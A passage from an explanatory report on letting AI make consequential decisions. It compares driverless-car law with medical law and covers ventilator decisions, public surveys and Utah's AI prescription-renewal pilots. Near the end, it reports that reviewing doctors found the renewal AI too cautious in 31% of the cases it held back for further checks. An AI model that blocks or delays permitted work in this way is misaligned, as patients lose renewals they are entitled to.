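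Because of this difference, keeping a person involved in bedside decisions does much less harm. Suppose doctors would stop treatment for 20 patients a year who would have woken, and the software would do so for 10. If hospitals ignored the software, 10 more patients could die than necessary. But if they stopped treatment only when both the doctors and the software gave a poor prognosis, at most 10 such patients would die, and probably fewer, though some patients would receive unwanted treatment.

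A driver could similarly stay at the wheel with automatic emergency braking as a backup. But she could still speed, drive drunk or fall asleep, and braking at the last second can't prevent every crash that results. She gets the full benefit of a car that drives better than she does only if she lets it drive.

### Will hospitals and patients replace doctors anyway?

Hospitals may hand over decisions without settling these arguments. In *The FHJ debate* (*Future Healthcare Journal*, 2024), Hatherley, Kinderlerer and colleagues argued over whether AI will replace clinical decision-making within our lifetimes.

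The philosophers Hatherley, Bjerring and Munch said AI will replace doctors' judgement in two ways. Hospitals will drive the change from the top down, because software is often cheaper than staff, doesn't tire and can't join a union. Hospitals can also get more consistent data by reducing doctors' role in collecting it, and new technology brings them prestige. Patients will drive the change from the bottom up, because AI advice is cheap and lets them manage more of their own care. Some people also find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing.

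They use "replacement" to mean that doctors become subordinate to the software, even if the doctors remain involved. A doctor who routinely signs off on a machine's decisions would count as replaced. They add that this future is neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

Kinderlerer and Threlfall, who both work in medicine, replied that a clinical decision is more than a diagnosis. Doctor and patient must reach a shared understanding of the illness and a plan for treating it. They also pointed to practical obstacles. Health records sit in separate, badly organised systems, large hospital computer projects often fail, and predictive models that looked accurate in development have proved ineffective or unsafe in use. Patients and doctors may also refuse to trust software that can't explain itself.

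Some of their evidence about language models is out of date because it comes from tests of older models that made hasty and unsafe decisions. The practical obstacles seem to remain, judging by the results of Epic's sepsis model. Both sides accepted that doctors working with AI may do better than AI alone. The meta-analysis of human–AI combinations casts doubt on this and gives hospitals another motive to remove the doctor.

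The motives on the philosophers' list explain why replacement might happen, but few of them are reasons to think it would be right. A hospital that saves money by shortening the review of ventilated patients hasn't shown that those patients are better off. The bottom-up route can't apply directly to the woman on the ventilator because she can't consult a chatbot, but her daughter can, and might come to the meeting with its answer in mind.

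### What does the public want?

Surveys and experiments consistently find that people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. In the nine studies reported in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants objected to machines making such decisions in driving, medicine, law and the military, even when the decisions had turned out well. Participants objected partly because they believed that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to advice, and describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

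For *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), Frost, Aquino and colleagues held eight online discussions of one to two hours with a total of 47 Australians in June 2022. Participants talked about AI in general and in healthcare, then watched a video about an app that checks symptoms. By the end, most "somewhat" supported AI in healthcare. They welcomed it as a source of information but opposed letting it make decisions about a patient's health or replace contact with doctors. One participant imagined a machine declaring a cancer not worth treating and said, "I don't want that decision made by a machine".

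About 89% of the participants had a university degree. The discussions took place before ChatGPT appeared, so opinion may have changed since. The researchers also didn't ask people to suppose that the machine made better decisions. As they talked, several participants moved towards "somewhat support" from both more enthusiastic and more hostile positions, which suggests that such opinions aren't firmly fixed.

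In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of reasoning people want from an AI. They surveyed 150 Americans online and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants compared three AIs that were supposed to be equally accurate: one that couldn't explain its process, one that explained reasoning foreign to human thinking, and one that reasoned like a thoughtful, informed person. About 87% of participants could imagine situations in which they would prefer the human-like one. Most chose it for allocating scarce kidneys, but fewer cared which AI predicted the weather.

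In one question, participants imagined buying a driverless car for their family and facing a crash in which someone would certainly be seriously harmed. They ranked six systems for making these decisions. Their favourite reasoned as they would with enough time and information, was easy to understand, and let them adjust its reasoning. The same system without the option to adjust it came second. An AI with unfamiliar reasoning that they could still understand and adjust came third.

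Participants thus wanted the car to do in one second what they would have chosen after long thought, which amounts to a policy set in advance. But the survey didn't offer a human driver as an option, so it can't show whether they wanted a machine to decide at all. All the systems were equally accurate, so it also can't show how many extra deaths people would accept to get reasoning they recognise. And an owner who can adjust the car's reasoning might set it to protect her family rather than a cyclist.

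Public aversion matters because machines can't save lives if people refuse to use them. If self-driving cars cause 50% fewer deaths per mile but drive 20% of the miles, they cut total deaths by 10%. If they cause 30% fewer deaths per mile but drive 60% of the miles, they cut total deaths by 18%. Developers therefore have a reason to build systems that people understand, even if those systems perform somewhat worse.

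People's aversion to machine decisions doesn't show that delegation is wrong. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who criticised the Moral Machine, arguing that a preference doesn't become moral because millions of people share it. The same is true of a preference for human decisions. The objection that machines drive worse fails once they drive better. One could also object that a patient deserves someone who understands what she stands to lose. Philosophers and the public have to judge that reason on its merits, however many people hold it.

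If the woman on the ventilator had written that she wanted a person to make the decision, her doctors would have a strong reason to respect that, even if the software's judgement was better, because the decision is about her own treatment. But a pedestrian who wants only human drivers on the road can't get her wish without exposing everyone else to human drivers too.

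## What does the law let a machine decide, and who is liable?

German law already allows cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and Britain has passed a law that will allow them too. But in most places, software can't renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets unless a licensed clinician approves it.

### How a car gets permission to drive itself

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions it is meant for. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or the road, ready to step in immediately, so the test assumes that the system fully replaces the human driver. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have qualified, because its operator's job was to watch the road.

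The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. This standard is stricter than Waymo's human benchmark and harder to check, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers. Ministers can't authorise an automated car until Parliament has approved the principles.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type. It states where the system may drive and whether someone must be ready to take over. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must keep the cars up to standard, and ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after a single traffic offence by a car. Some provisions of the Act are not yet in force, and the government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

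German law has allowed driverless vehicles on the country's roads since July 2021. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and the state authorities approve the area where it will run. A "technical supervisor" doesn't have to watch constantly but must be available to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The law also makes the German ethics commission's ban on weighing personal characteristics a technical requirement.

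The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which used to mean a human. Since July 2022, an amendment has let an automated system meet this requirement if it complies with national rules. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h, with a driver who can take over. The UN's vehicle forum had a much broader regulation on its agenda for June 2026 that would require companies to present a documented case that their system is safe. It could not take effect before about January 2027, because countries get six months to object.

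The United States has no federal driving test for automated systems. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls. States decide who may drive. California requires permits for driverless services, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, so Waymo commits the offence when one of its cars illegally passes a school bus in Austin.

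### Who pays, and who can go to prison?

In Britain, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Germany holds the vehicle's keeper liable without proof of fault, and doubles the usual limit to €10 million per accident if an automated system was driving. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, also let victims claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence.

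British law calls the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, she commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, but she can still face prosecution for being drunk or unlicensed.

Her immunity ends when the car has prompted her to take over and the time allowed has run out. If she is asleep, she becomes liable from that moment, unless the car then fails to deal safely with her lack of response. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the time hadn't run out, so her defence could depend on data recorded by the car.

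Other people can face long sentences after a death.

| What the person did | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|
| Ran a car on the road with no driver and no licensed oversight, and it killed someone | Life |
| Switched on self-driving in a car that was obviously in a dangerous state, and it killed someone | Life |
| Gave the government false safety information that hid the kind of risk that later killed someone | 14 years |
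| Endangered road users in a way that made a self-driving car break a traffic law and kill someone (not in Scotland) | 14 years |

If no death or serious injury results, giving false safety information carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison, and senior managers who connive in it are also guilty. Cruise's 2023 report, which omitted that its car had dragged a woman, would probably have fallen under this lesser offence, because Cruise misled the regulator only after she was hurt. In the United States, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

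German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. After a death, prosecutors would have to find a particular engineer, manager or technical supervisor who had been negligent, which may be impossible if hundreds of people each contributed a little to the software. In Arizona, prosecutors charged Uber's backup driver but not Uber.

American families usually seek compensation by suing the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend.

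McGee accepted blame. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and Tesla argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The jury still found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict.

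The main question in the case was whether Tesla had encouraged drivers to rely too much on Autopilot. The victims' lawyers argued that the company had oversold it and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and the jury found the design defective and the warnings inadequate. A company can therefore share the blame even if the driver was supposed to be in control. The verdict is less useful for predicting who would be liable in a driverless taxi crash, because the jury assigned 67% of the blame to the driver.

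### Why medical law expects a clinician

Most US state laws on medicine and pharmacy assume that a licensed human issues each prescription, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles. A licence covers a whole career, but a licence holder still has to make or approve each decision and answer for it. If a patient dies because a doctor fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague, the family can sue and the licensing board can revoke the doctor's licence.

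In the US, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, which usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises professionals, provided they can check the basis of its advice themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption. For example, it said it would not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software merely for giving a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. But software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm that warns staff of a stroke, still counts as a device, because a doctor in an emergency has no time to check its reasoning.

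Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The article requires two people to confirm a system's output only for certain systems that identify individuals from their faces or other physical features. It does not require a person to approve every medical decision.

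An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as emergency triage software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is experimenting with suspending the licensing rule. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement that lets the health-technology start-up Doctronic use its AI to renew prescriptions, and the service opened to patients around the end of the year.

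The patient confirms her identity and tells a chatbot which medicine she needs. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass her to a doctor, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of about 190 medicines leaves out controlled drugs, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. It still included some drugs that can be dangerous, such as blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them.

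The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the agreement's three phases. In Phase One, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In Phase Three, doctors check only a random sample.

On 20 April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They complained that they had heard of it only after it was running, and argued that a renewal is a medical decision because someone has to check that the drug still works, the dose is still right and no new danger has appeared. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

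The state refused the next day, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal. But in May the office accepted some of the criticism. It noted in a memorandum that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected but not her latest kidney test or a new diagnosis. It recommended dropping flecainide, encouraging patients to share their full records, and asking people on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital.

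The office also defended the pilot by comparing it with ordinary practice. Busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without asking a doctor. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her face to face.

Its argument about benefits is weaker. It cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But many patients stop taking their medicines because of cost, side effects or confusing instructions, and renewing a prescription faster doesn't solve those problems.

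### Do renewals now run without review?

Reports of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals contradict each other. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI was already prescribing with "no doctor required". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), first published in JAMA Health Forum, says doctors would review the output for the first 250 patients. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the figure as 250 renewals for each class of drug.

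The evidence indicates that no renewal had gone out without a doctor's approval by October 2026. The state said in April and May that the pilot was in Phase One. In July, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), found that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though the company expected full automation soon. An October report from the Hungarian news site Origo, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), describes the same arrangement. Fortune appears to have reported what the agreement would later allow as if it were already happening.

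According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally move to Phase Two after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a separate decision.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. This suggests that without their review, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that the doctor didn't support. In the other 28% of cases, the AI recommended getting more information or checking more closely, and Origo reports that doctors thought it too cautious in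 31% of these.

A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous mistake. The office says on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. It adds that Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. But the doctors work for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review.

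Even 250 renewals without serious harm would be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/r rule used earlier for driverless cars, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate of serious harm above 1.2%, or about one in 83. To show that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000 renewals, a company would need about 30,000 renewals without any.

### Does the pilot break federal law?

Utah can waive only its own rules. In a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, summarised in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, the law professors Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh raise two objections to Doctronic's software under federal law. The software may be a medical device, which would normally need FDA review, and it doesn't appear to have had any. Federal law also requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise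 a refill, and Gerke thinks the plain meaning is a human being. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify under certain conditions.

The objection about the practitioner is weak while a doctor approves each renewal, but it would be much stronger in Phases Two and Three. The objection about the device already applies. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to Gerke, the FDA has taken no action so far.

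An injured patient can still sue, because the agreement leaves her legal remedies intact. Doctronic tried to limit those remedies in its terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover that includes AI.

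### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients AI prescriptions for acne. Patients scan their faces with a phone and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, so it starts treatments rather than continuing ones a doctor started.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how doctors will review the AI's prescriptions less closely as Nolla's pilot proceeds. For the first 100 patients, a doctor checks prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor checks them weekly after they go out. After that, doctors check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

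The risk from acne cream is low, and the most likely side effects are redness and peeling. The pilot matters here because it removes the doctor's original decision, which the state had cited as a safeguard for renewals.

A federal programme called ADVOCATE targets heart failure, a much more dangerous disease. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, which funds ambitious medical research, announced it in January 2026. The agency wants developers to build an AI agent that manages patients around the clock, including their medicines, and a second AI that supervises the first. Utah excludes unstable patients and those who need continuous monitoring from its pilots, but they are among the people such an agent could help most. Unlike Doctronic, the programme plans from the start to seek FDA authorisation.

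### Does the time budget explain the difference?

Regulators who approve an automated driving system accept millions of decisions that nobody will review, whereas under medical law a licensed person is expected to take responsibility for each decision. The obvious explanation is that nobody can review a braking decision in under a second, but a doctor can review a prescription renewal the next day.

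| Decision | Time available | What the authorities approve | Does a person review each decision first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car brakes | About a second | The automated system, or the company's permit to run it | No |
| An implanted defibrillator gives a shock | Seconds | The device; a doctor then chooses the patient and settings | No |
| Software warns of a stroke | Minutes | The software, as a device | Yes, a clinician decides on treatment |
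| Doctronic's AI renews a prescription | Usually days | A temporary waiver of state rules | Yes, in Phase One |
| Doctors stop a ventilator | Days | The doctors' licences | Yes |

The defibrillator is good evidence for this explanation. Although it is a medical device, the law treats it much like a driverless car, because the FDA approves the model and not each shock. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval, which implanted defibrillators go through, blocks many state-law claims against the manufacturer.

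German law also leaves the decision to a person when the vehicle can safely wait for one. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop and propose the manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor".

But driving law also leaves decisions to the machine when there is time for a person to make them. Nobody has to approve a car's speed each time it approaches a school, though the company has months to consider it. Cruise's software had minutes to find out whether anyone was under the car, but no rule required it to check. In medicine, the FDA authorised software in 2018 that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, although patients could easily wait for a doctor to read them. Utah's later phases would remove advance review from a decision that can usually wait days.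 A lack of time can make it necessary to replace the human entirely, but regulators also allow this when there is plenty of time.

A better predictor of what the law lets a machine decide may be whether regulators can define a correct result beforehand and count the failures. They can do this for crashes, shocks and eye disease. It is harder for a prescription renewal, because the harm may appear months later and people might never connect it with the drug. For the woman on the ventilator, regulators cannot define the correct result without knowing what she valued.

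The two fields also assign responsibility differently when a machine takes over. In Britain, when a car drives itself, responsibility moves from the user to the company. In Utah, every AI prescription still carries the name of a licensed doctor, even if the doctor never sees it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing authority won't discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber. The patient can still sue.
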